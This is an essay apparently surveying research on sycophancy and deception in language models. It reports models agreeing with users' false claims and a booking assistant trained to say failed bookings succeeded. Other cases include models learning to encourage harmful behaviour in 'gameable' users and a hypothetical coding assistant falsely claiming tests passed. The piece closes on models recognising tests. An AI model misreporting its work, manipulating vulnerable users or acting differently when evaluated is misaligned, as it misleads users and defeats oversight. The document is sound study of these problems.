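According to the approval explanation, the model agrees because it believes the user wants agreement. According to the evidence explanation, the model treats "I think it's Mercury" as information about planets, much like a line in a textbook, and gives it too much weight. The named-answer explanation is the text-cue explanation applied to opinions, in which the word "Mercury" in the prompt makes the model more likely to reply "Mercury", no matter who wrote the prompt.

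Only the approval explanation requires a belief about what the user wants. The evidence explanation requires at most an estimate of how reliable she is, and the named-answer explanation requires no view of her at all. They make different predictions when a researcher changes the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Approval | Evidence | Named answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | Yields less | Depends on who seems more reliable | No change |
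| That other speaker has a better record | No change | Yields more | No change |
| The user will never see the answer | Yields less | No change | No change |
| The user hopes for an answer but doesn't claim it is right | Yields | Doesn't yield | Yields |
| The user doubts the model's answer but names no other | Yields | Yields | Doesn't yield |

### Changing the speaker and the audience

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran most of these tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and on the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. They used the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked as most plausible. In some versions the sentence gave the user's own view ("I believe the answer is…"). In others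 the claim came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several sources in agreement or a lookup tool that the model called.

The credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The lookup tool was especially influential, and for most models a user's report of what the tool had returned was nearly as influential as the tool itself. The approval explanation does not easily account for this, because a user who reports a tool's result presumably likes agreement as much as a user who gives her own opinion, yet the models followed the reported result much more than the opinion.

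The researchers also gave an outside source a record of being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as the figure rose, as the evidence explanation predicts. Up to a point, this is also what a sensible reader would do. Suppose a question has four options, and a source that errs picks one of the three wrong options at random. The strength of its evidence for the option it names, against the model's own answer, is

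p / ((1 − p) / 3)

where p is the source's accuracy. The ratio is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 3 at 50% and 0.75 at 20%. A model that starts out thinking its own answer ten times as likely as the named one should switch for the first source, because the odds become 27 to 10 in favour of the named answer. It should keep its answer for the other two. A user who only says "I believe" comes with no such figure, so nobody can calculate exactly how far she should move the model.

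When the user backed one wrong option and an outside source backed another, models that changed their answer usually sided with the one that seemed more trustworthy, which was the source, often by a wide margin.

The researchers told models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers also checked that the models understood the instruction and could act on it. In a side task, for example, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing if she didn't, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way.

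Both versions included an instruction that only factual correctness counted towards the model's score, which may have weakened any tendency to please before the audience changed. But the models still followed the user, even though her approval could not improve their score. This result is hard to reconcile with a model that predicts what this user will think of its answer. A habit of agreeing, acquired in training and applied whether or not anyone will see the answer, would fit much better.

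Models that resist users also tend to resist good sources. In a further comparison, the model had originally got half of the questions wrong, and for those the added claim gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. These rates include useful corrections, so they don't measure sycophancy alone. Still, a test that varied only the user's opinion would make Opus 5 look far better than Sonnet 5 and would not show how rarely Opus 5 accepted corrections.

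Opus 5 may be surer of its answers. Comparing a model with itself avoids that problem, so the researchers added system prompts that warned models against deferring to the user. The models then followed the user less, but they also followed other sources less, even though the prompts didn't mention any. Among the commercial models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

### Removing a thousand weights

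To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the model, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for individual weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how setting it to zero would affect a sycophantic answer:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The loss ℓ is high when the model assigns an answer a low probability, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight w. They averaged this over 512 sycophantic answers and protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranked remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

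On new questions with familiar wording, Llama gave in to the user 57.4% of the time before the change and 37.5% after it. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. In Qwen, the rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Both models did about as well as before on most other tasks, including learning invented labels from examples in the prompt.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had used no such sources to select the weights. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source's effect on that answer's log-odds fell from 6.14 to 2.86. This was a larger proportional loss than the drop in Llama's response to users' false claims, from 5.59 to 3.63. Qwen kept more of its response to corrections, which fell from 24.86 to 18.72, while its response to false claims fell from 16.37 to 9.42.

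The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the original weights. The overlap is therefore substantial, but the model may also have some mechanisms specific to users.

### Signs that the user matters

In the same study, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another unnamed person, which is evidence that the user has a special effect. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end. It asked models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, then with the user's. All six models in the comparison moved further for the user, but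 the size of the difference varied widely. In GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.323, and the user's raised them by only 0.075 more. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's raised the log-odds by 1.163 more.

Atwell and colleagues count the extra movement as sycophancy. That assumes the user's view and the third party's are equally good evidence. It might be reasonable for a model to give the user's view more weight, since the user has at least read the question, whereas "someone else" might have guessed.

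Models distinguish internally between a "verified source" and a user who claims expertise. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, wrote prompts in which one or the other endorsed the same wrong answer. They derived one direction in activation space from each kind of prompt and removed it. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 69.6 percentage points and with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 41.6 points and with the source by 10.8. Yet the two directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 across models. Perhaps both mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small part of each encodes who did.

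If a model agrees with users because it treats their opinions as evidence, the user's expertise should matter a great deal. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models with users who introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts and then gave a wrong answer. The user's level changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. With the same credentials, agreement was on average 13.6 points higher when the wrong answer was introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe". In these models, whether the opinion is the user's own seems to affect agreement more than the user's expertise does.

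Wang and colleagues found that the average activations for the three levels of expertise were nearly the same, with similarities of 0.90 or more. This is not enough to support their conclusion that the models do not encode expertise, because Kumar and Chopra's directions were at least as similar and had clearly different effects.

One of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B, does respond to expertise in another setting. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave it medical exam questions followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." On questions it could answer unaided, its accuracy fell to 15% when a physician endorsed the wrong option. It fell much less when the same hint came from a first-year medical student. Perhaps the model weighs what third parties say and simply goes along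 with users. But the experiments differ in other ways too. For example, Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put it after.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's false claim from the start of the prompt to the end made five models yield to it more, by up to 9.9 points. Moving the claim doesn't make it better evidence, so something like the named-answer explanation must account for part of the effect.

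Users' wishes provide a cleaner test than their opinions because a wish is not evidence about the correct answer. In some of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's prompts for the two small models, the user made no claim and only expressed a hope, as in "I'd be pleased if you said…" Llama followed these hopes 57.7% of the time, about as often as it followed stated beliefs. Qwen followed them 73.6% of the time, much more often than it followed beliefs. The evidence explanation can't account for this. The approval explanation can, and so can the named-answer explanation, since the hope mentions an option.

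### Agreement as a trained habit

There is also a good reason to expect training to produce agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases agreement with false claims. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user earns one reward and every answer that corrects her earns another:

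odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and that agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting. With β = 1, the rate rises to 29%, and with β = 2 it rises to 40%. If the model almost never agreed before training, the rate barely changes. In their experiments, rewards often did favour agreement, and optimising for them shifted the models' behaviour accordingly.

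The equation has no term for the model's beliefs about anyone. If raters prefer agreement, training makes agreement more common, whether the model learns "this user wants me to agree" or only "agree". Similarly, a waiter may say "excellent choice" after every order because the phrase has brought tips, without considering whether each customer wants praise. Sycophancy could therefore come from training on raters' approval even if the model has no belief during a conversation about what the user wants. This would also explain why hiding the answer from the user made so little difference.

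### Heads that register an opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced the effect of the statement "I believe the answer is (B)" through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They copied the last token's activations from a run without the statement into a run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying began to restore the right answer at around layer 12.

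To find where the model retrieves an answer, they used a second comparison without an opinion. They swapped the labels of two options, which moved the right answer from (D) to (B), and patched again. This time patching had little effect before layer 17. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it biases what the model retrieves.

In Llama, a small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the model's sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, more heads carry it.

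When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before. This rules out the simplest named-answer explanation for these models, that they repeat something they have just read. They could still favor any answer that the prompt suggests. But the models also changed their answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?", which suggests no particular answer. Only four of the top ten heads were the same then, and several of the others encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

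The opinion heads may not represent what the user believes. To believe that the user thinks the answer is hydrogen, a model has to represent hydrogen and also connect it to the user as something she thinks. Sixing Chen and colleagues used probes to show which answer the heads carried, but always attributed the opinion to the user, so the heads might carry only the information that somebody has endorsed hydrogen.

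Kumar and Chopra's results make it more likely that the model also records who endorsed the answer. Their prompts first identified the speaker as either a verified expert or the user, then gave the same claim. Shifting the activations from the expert pattern towards the user pattern removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how far the models followed the two speakers. Kumar and Chopra caution that the shift may change more than the speaker's identity. The model could also record who made a claim without recording whether that person believes it, since people sometimes repeat things they doubt.

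A prompt such as "My brother says it's hydrogen, but I'm sure he's wrong" would help distinguish heads that register any endorsed answer from heads that register the user's opinion, because only the first kind should still represent hydrogen. Researchers could also disable the opinion heads and ask, "Which answer did I choose?" If the model still answers correctly, it represents the user's opinion somewhere else, and the heads only let that opinion influence its answer. If it can't, the heads are a better candidate for a belief about the user. The use criterion requires more. A model that believes the user thinks the answer is hydrogen should be able to predict what she will write in her exam and explain her mistake to her. So far, the evidence shows only that the user's opinion makes the model more likely to give the same answer.

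### Flattery and what the user wants

Social sycophancy seems to require more. "Did I mess up?" names no answer, so a model that wants to please has to work out which verdict the user would welcome. (A model that is kind to everybody could skip that step.)

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assumed about the people writing to them. When a user wondered whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.3 that the user "knows they may be in the wrong but seeks validation or reassurance". On questions about personal conduct and relationships, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. On trivia questions that included the user's guess, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common.

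They then had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support, and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. Steering towards that assumption made the replies more validating, and steering away from it made them less so. The same method had weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy.

By contrast, removing the 1,000 weights reduced factual sycophancy but had no consistent effect on social sycophancy. In Llama, the share of replies to personal questions that validated the user fell only from 88% to 83%, and feedback on mathematical work became more positive. The two interventions differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that factual and social sycophancy have largely different mechanisms, and that social sycophancy, unlike factual sycophancy, depends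 on something like a view of the user.

That view concerns what the user wants, so the model needs no opinion about what she believes. It may also be a default assumption about people in general. Cheng and colleagues had people read statements that hinted at a wish for reassurance. In 94% of answers, people said the writer wanted emotional support or validation from a human listener, compared with 58% when they imagined putting the same statements to an AI. The models' assumptions were closer to the answers about human listeners. The models may have learned from human conversations what people want from each other, and applied it to users who want something else from a machine.

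Cheng and colleagues decline to call these assumptions beliefs, and they warn that their probes may detect features of language that accompany a wish for support. Some of the probes were also trained on scores from another model, such as Gemini, so they captured that model's assessment of the user, which may not match Llama's. Steering towards "wants objectivity" unexpectedly made the replies more evasive. If the model had come to believe that the user wanted objectivity, its replies should have become more direct, so that probe probably measures something else.

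### What to fix, and what it costs

If models agree because training rewards agreement, the reward is what should be changed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. The penalty applies when the model agrees with a false claim, so a developer has to know which claims are false. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

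If models treat the user's word as stronger evidence than it is, the aim is to correct how much it counts, and the main risk is making them stubborn. One prompt against sycophancy cut Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, a bigger reduction than removing weights from the model achieved. But it also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. Atwell and colleagues instead trained the smallest Llama 3.2 model to update its probabilities consistently. This largely removed the extra effect of the user's opinion, which fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from roughly zero to 0.657.

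If the model tends to favor an answer because it appears in the prompt, a developer could have the model answer the question before it sees the user's opinion, or disable the attention heads that respond to that opinion. Either change would also prevent the model from using the opinion when the user is right. Sixing Chen and colleagues checked that their models still answered questions well when no opinion was given, but not whether the models could still use a correct suggestion.

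A remedy that addresses only deference to users would leave models open to misleading documents and search results. In seven of the eight models Kumar and Chopra tested, a single note from a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers.

The obvious remedy for social sycophancy is to correct the model's view of what the user wants. Steering the model's assumptions reduced validation about as much as steering against sycophancy directly, and it lowered the overall quality of the replies far less. But a model that assumes everybody wants a frank assessment will be wrong about people who want comfort. The model could ask users which they want, although this would help little with the user who thinks Mercury has the shortest day. She may sincerely say that she wants the truth and still lead the model to name the wrong planet.

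## Whether deception requires a belief about the listener

If a user says that Mercury has the shortest day and a model agrees, it leaves her with a false belief. Whether the model deceived her depends on the definition of deception, and those used by safety researchers require very different things of the model.

### What the definitions require

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Their definition deliberately doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. It requires a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and that arises because the system is optimising for something else, such as winning or pleasing people. They count sycophancy as deception, along with the feints of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that sends troops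 to places it isn't going to attack. A program could learn to feint because feints win games, without representing what its opponent thinks.

Francis Rhys Ward and others proposed a stricter, formal definition in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) states that a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener has a false belief about the claim, and the speaker does not believe the claim. In the paper's example, an opponent must decide whether to attack a defender who may be strong or weak. A weak defender stands its ground, and the opponent mistakes it for a strong one and does not attack. The defender caused that decision intentionally if it would have retreated, honestly revealing its weakness, had it been certain that no attack was coming. We can therefore test for intention by guaranteeing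 the outcome and checking whether the speaker still misleads the listener.

This definition requires little of the speaker's beliefs about the world, since a speaker with no view of the claim also fails to believe it. Its requirements about the listener are less obvious. In ordinary usage a deceiver intends the listener to hold a false belief, but in the formal version the speaker intends the listener to make a particular decision and might not represent the listener's false belief. The definition also refers only to behaviour, so it doesn't require the speaker to represent the listener's mind internally.

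Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, require a belief about the listener. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so it acts because of the effect it intends to have on someone's mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the psychologists' version of the argument, which is that the deceiver's plan depends on the victim having a false belief, so the deceiver has to understand that others can be wrong.

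| Definition | Belief about the world | Belief about the listener | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (Park and colleagues) | None | None | A regular pattern of creating false beliefs that serves some end other than truth |
| Intentional, in its formal version | The speaker does not believe the claim | None stated, but the speaker's behaviour must depend on the listener's decision | The listener has a false belief |
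| Strategic (Smith and colleagues) | The speaker takes the claim to be false | The speaker expects to change what the listener believes | The speaker is pursuing some outcome |

A researcher can also model the listener without assuming that the AI does. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a trusting listener who assigns a probability of 1 − ε to anything the speaker states. If ε is 0.05, this listener is 95% sure of a false statement after hearing it. The researcher can then calculate how far a conversation would mislead such a listener, whatever the AI represents.

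### A coding assistant and a novice

Suppose a coding assistant writes a function and runs no tests. It tells a novice that the code passed its tests, but tells an expert who makes the same request that the code is untested.

On the functional definition, the assistant deceives novices if it regularly misinforms them because reassurance earned good ratings in training. A single false report is not enough. We don't need to know what, if anything, the assistant represents about novices.

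On the intentional definition, we have to show that the assistant doesn't believe the tests passed and that it makes the false report to influence what the novice does, such as accepting the code. To test the second condition, we could tell the assistant that the project will use the code whatever it reports. If the false reports stop, getting the code accepted was probably the aim. If they continue, it wasn't, though the assistant might have another aim, such as getting the novice's thanks.

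The false report has three possible explanations. The assistant may be mistaken about the tests, it may have learned to give reassuring reports in reply to text that sounds like a novice's, or it may be trying to mislead this person. Mistakes could be more common with novices, because they give vaguer instructions, so the task and files should be identical and only the user should vary. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

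| Change to the conversation | Mistake | Learned response to novice-sounding text | Attempt to mislead this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log says plainly that no tests ran | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The novice borrows an expert's phrasing but says she can't check test results | No effect | Stops | Continues |
| An expert writes like a beginner but has the test log open | No effect | Starts | Doesn't start |
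| The novice says a colleague will rerun the tests tonight | No effect | Continues | Stops |
| The novice says she is happy to take untested code | No effect | Continues | Stops |

The last two changes are the most useful because they alter what a lie could achieve while the user still sounds like a novice. Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

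No single row is conclusive. Training could have taught the assistant to be honest whenever it sees "A colleague will rerun the tests." A researcher should therefore use several ways of exposing the lie, including some the assistant is unlikely to have met in training. She could also ask the assistant about the tests in a separate copy of the conversation. If it says they passed, it may be mistaken, but Smith and colleagues point out that a model keeping up a lie may lie there too.

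Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied two families of open models in guessing games and stock trading. Some of the behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. But other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving. An attempt to mislead is therefore a serious possibility in the coding case, though it would still need separate evidence.

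### Models that learned whom to mislead

The closest experimental parallel is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model held many conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

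In one setting, users asked a model for help with a booking. The booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see, and they tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that a judge model flagged as harmful, the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The new tactic came from a different course of training, so the model didn't have to work it out during a conversation, the way a liar might.

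The selective behaviour appeared in a therapy setting, where people discussed problems such as gambling or drinking. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for endorsing what they wanted to do. The model received notes describing these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

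In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the character traits with a favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to behave badly towards people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. Liking red has nothing to do with being easy to mislead, so a learned response to a cue can produce the whole pattern even if the model doesn't recognise that anyone is gullible.

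In another variant, the two groups of users started with identical messages and notes, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the other group. To do this, the model must pick up something about the user during the conversation, but perhaps only which replies tend to come before a good rating.

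Williams and colleagues also let a model trained with 10% gameable users reason in a hidden scratchpad. There, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often appeared willing to manipulate people for their own good. This would be evidence of intent if the scratchpad reflected how the model reached its answers, but Williams and colleagues say they cannot establish that it did.

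The coding case involves both lying and singling out particular users, but the experiments don't combine the two. The booking model lied, although its training gave it no reason to single anyone out. The therapy model did single out some users, but mostly to encourage them, which doesn't require saying anything false.

### When the cue is missing or subtle

A model can only target users it can identify. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated users. The share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from none to half, and the opening messages gave little sign of which users these were. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged that half of these people had behaved badly.

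For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. In the runs with the most validation-seekers, the average increase was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

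Zhang and colleagues used two measures to find out whether the model had become worse at recognising fault:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of blameless posters the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it clears people more readily. Before training, the model cleared 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault posters, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. If those shares rose to, say, 73% and 47%, d′ would still be 0.69 but c would fall to −0.27. In the experiment, c similarly fell as the share of validation-seekers rose, but d′ did not. The model had become more lenient with everybody, which requires no belief about any particular user.

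When the training conversations stated what users wanted, the model targeted those who wanted validation. It told them they were not at fault at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were, and was stricter with other users than before. An arbitrary tag marking the type of user did not produce targeting, which seems to conflict with the favourite-colour result. But Zhang and colleagues tested the tag in only one run, which also settled into a different pattern of rewards.

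The kind of cue that marks a user as gameable also matters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in adapted versions of Williams and colleagues' settings, with half the users gameable. Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and targeting was −0.84) but more in a general advice setting (+0.81). The therapy prompts stated that the user was vulnerable, while in the advice setting the model had to infer this from the user's validation-seeking writing style.

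Eshuijs and colleagues then made the advice setting more like therapy, one step at a time. Casting the chatbot as a therapist removed the positive correlation. The results came close to those of the therapy setting only when the two groups also wrote in the same style. Larger models seem more careful when the prompt states that someone is vulnerable, but better at exploiting vulnerability that shows only in how the person writes. A test of the coding assistant should therefore include novices who never say they are novices.

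Models can also target people without any such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option they would not otherwise recommend. Customers disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite. The researchers counted replies that used the disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, and calculated

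targeting = (increase due to the goal, vulnerable customers) − (increase due to the goal, other customers)

In the nine open models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. For customers who said they didn't understand how these things work, it was −3.4 points, so the models used a lack of knowledge less than they used knowledge. This is some evidence against expecting assistants to exploit novices, but it isn't a direct test, because flattering a knowledgeable customer could count as exploitation here, and a lie to a novice about test results need not mention their inexperience. The models also varied widely. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, while the newest Gemini model tested had targeting scores of about 20 points for both distress and money worries.

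Differences in treatment may also be an unintended result of training. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that reward models, which score replies during training, gave identical replies different scores depending on how the user was described. One reward model gave its most favourable scores when the user was described as anxious and vulnerable, while another gave its least favourable. A chatbot trained with either could learn to treat such users differently, even though nobody chose this and the chatbot had no plan for them.

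### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Many researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive plea for an orange, and he may have learned only that signing a lot brought food.

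Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks controls, has unclear theories and makes unwarranted claims about what models want or understand. In one famous anecdote, which Park and colleagues cite as strategic deception, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have impaired vision. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. In another study, models underperformed on certain questions after being told to, which might only show that they follow instructions. To support a claim of deception, Summerfield and colleagues want evidence that the system privately kept an accurate view of the facts while saying something else.

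Summerfield and colleagues don't argue that models can't scheme, and defenders of the research can accept their call for controls while disputing other points. One well-documented lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, even if it is weak evidence of how often the model does. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors playing a part, but users deal with the assistant character, so its beliefs and aims matter to them even if the network has none. Smith and colleagues note that strategic deception is difficult to discuss without attributing mental states.

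Scientists have also underestimated animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how a fear of anthropomorphism led earlier scientists to deny complex thought in animals, which later work found in apes, crows and octopuses. We can't infer from either history whether the coding assistant acts from habit or intention. A researcher who assumed either answer could easily be wrong, which is a reason to run the experiments in which the two predict different replies.

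### Why deception detectors lack labels

Many researchers hope to build detectors that recognise deception from a model's activations. To evaluate a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples of strategic deception don't yet exist.

If the coding assistant's false reports are a learned response, labelling them as strategic deception makes the test misleading. A detector could fail the test despite recognising every real attempt to mislead, or pass it by recognising only the learned response. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

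Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, but added stage directions such as "I snap to attention". It may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemini had come to believe the prompt. If so, its claims to be Qwen were false but sincere.

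They consider several ways around the problem. Researchers can clearly label a case as deception when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive, but this misses silent deception, where a detector is most needed. Researchers could instead look for statements that the model believes to be false. They would then not need to show that the model has a belief about the listener, but they would still need to show what it believes about the world, and role-play would still be a problem.

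### Which safety arguments need which standard

The functional definition is enough for arguments about harm. A novice who relies on untested code is equally badly off whether the assistant planned to mislead her or did so out of habit. But researchers have to measure the effect on people, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures it separately from how often models try to manipulate. Jiang and colleagues cite its finding that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

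Much monitoring also doesn't require claims about belief. For example, a program can check a model's statement that "all tests passed" against the test log. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation. The classifiers scored about 90 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, even when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal.

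Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because developers can measure sycophancy and train against it, but a model that deceives deliberately might also try to defeat the measurements. That argument depends on the stronger standard, since it assumes that the model knows something about its overseers, wants a particular outcome and acts on both.

To predict what a model will do in new situations, we also need to know why it misled people before. If the coding assistant lies only because a user's text sounds like a novice's, it will keep lying to novices who are about to catch it and be honest with experts who never check. If it is trying to mislead, we should expect it to be honest with those novices and lie to those experts. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often carried over from one setting to another, but their models might have learned only to respond to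 cues, so the carry-over doesn't show whether a model is trying to mislead.

Blaming the model requires at least the intentional definition, and perhaps more. Shkolnikov argues that even a genuinely deceptive mechanism would not show that the model was the agent of the deception, because the objective or strategy may have come from elsewhere. Blaming a company can be difficult because its role may be hard to detect. When the company in Jiang and colleagues' study told its assistant to hide the goal, classifiers trained on openly stated goals scored only 53 to 61 at telling whether a push came from the company's instructions. But a developer who rewards an assistant for pleasing people who can't see the test log can be at fault for the resulting lies, even if the assistant has no beliefs about those people.

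## Whether a model believes it is talking to an evaluator

A coding assistant that lied only to people who couldn't check its work would pass any safety test in which it recognised the tester. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that an interaction is a test and not ordinary use. This is part of situational awareness, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues define as a model knowing that it is a model and being able to recognise whether it is currently in testing or in use (cited in Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

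Whether an interaction is a test usually depends on who the model is talking to, but not always. An ordinary user may test a chatbot's limits out of curiosity, and a benchmark question may come from nobody in particular. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the company tested the model, describes several suspicions, only some of which are about an evaluator. During training, after many turns of an increasingly emotional conversation, the model listed possible explanations: a creative writing exercise, a "social engineering test", a genuine person who had got swept up in the conversation, or someone testing its boundaries. In other cases it suspected a test because a database was empty, or because a theorem it had to prove was false.

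### How recognition distorts a result

Developers test models to predict what they will do in ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the observed rate of bad behaviour mixes two different rates:

observed rate = (1 − q) × r + q × s

q is the share of tests that the model recognises, r is how often it misbehaves in tests it doesn't recognise, and s is how often it misbehaves in those it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and never in those it recognises. If it recognises half of them, r is 2%. If it recognises 95%, r is 20%.

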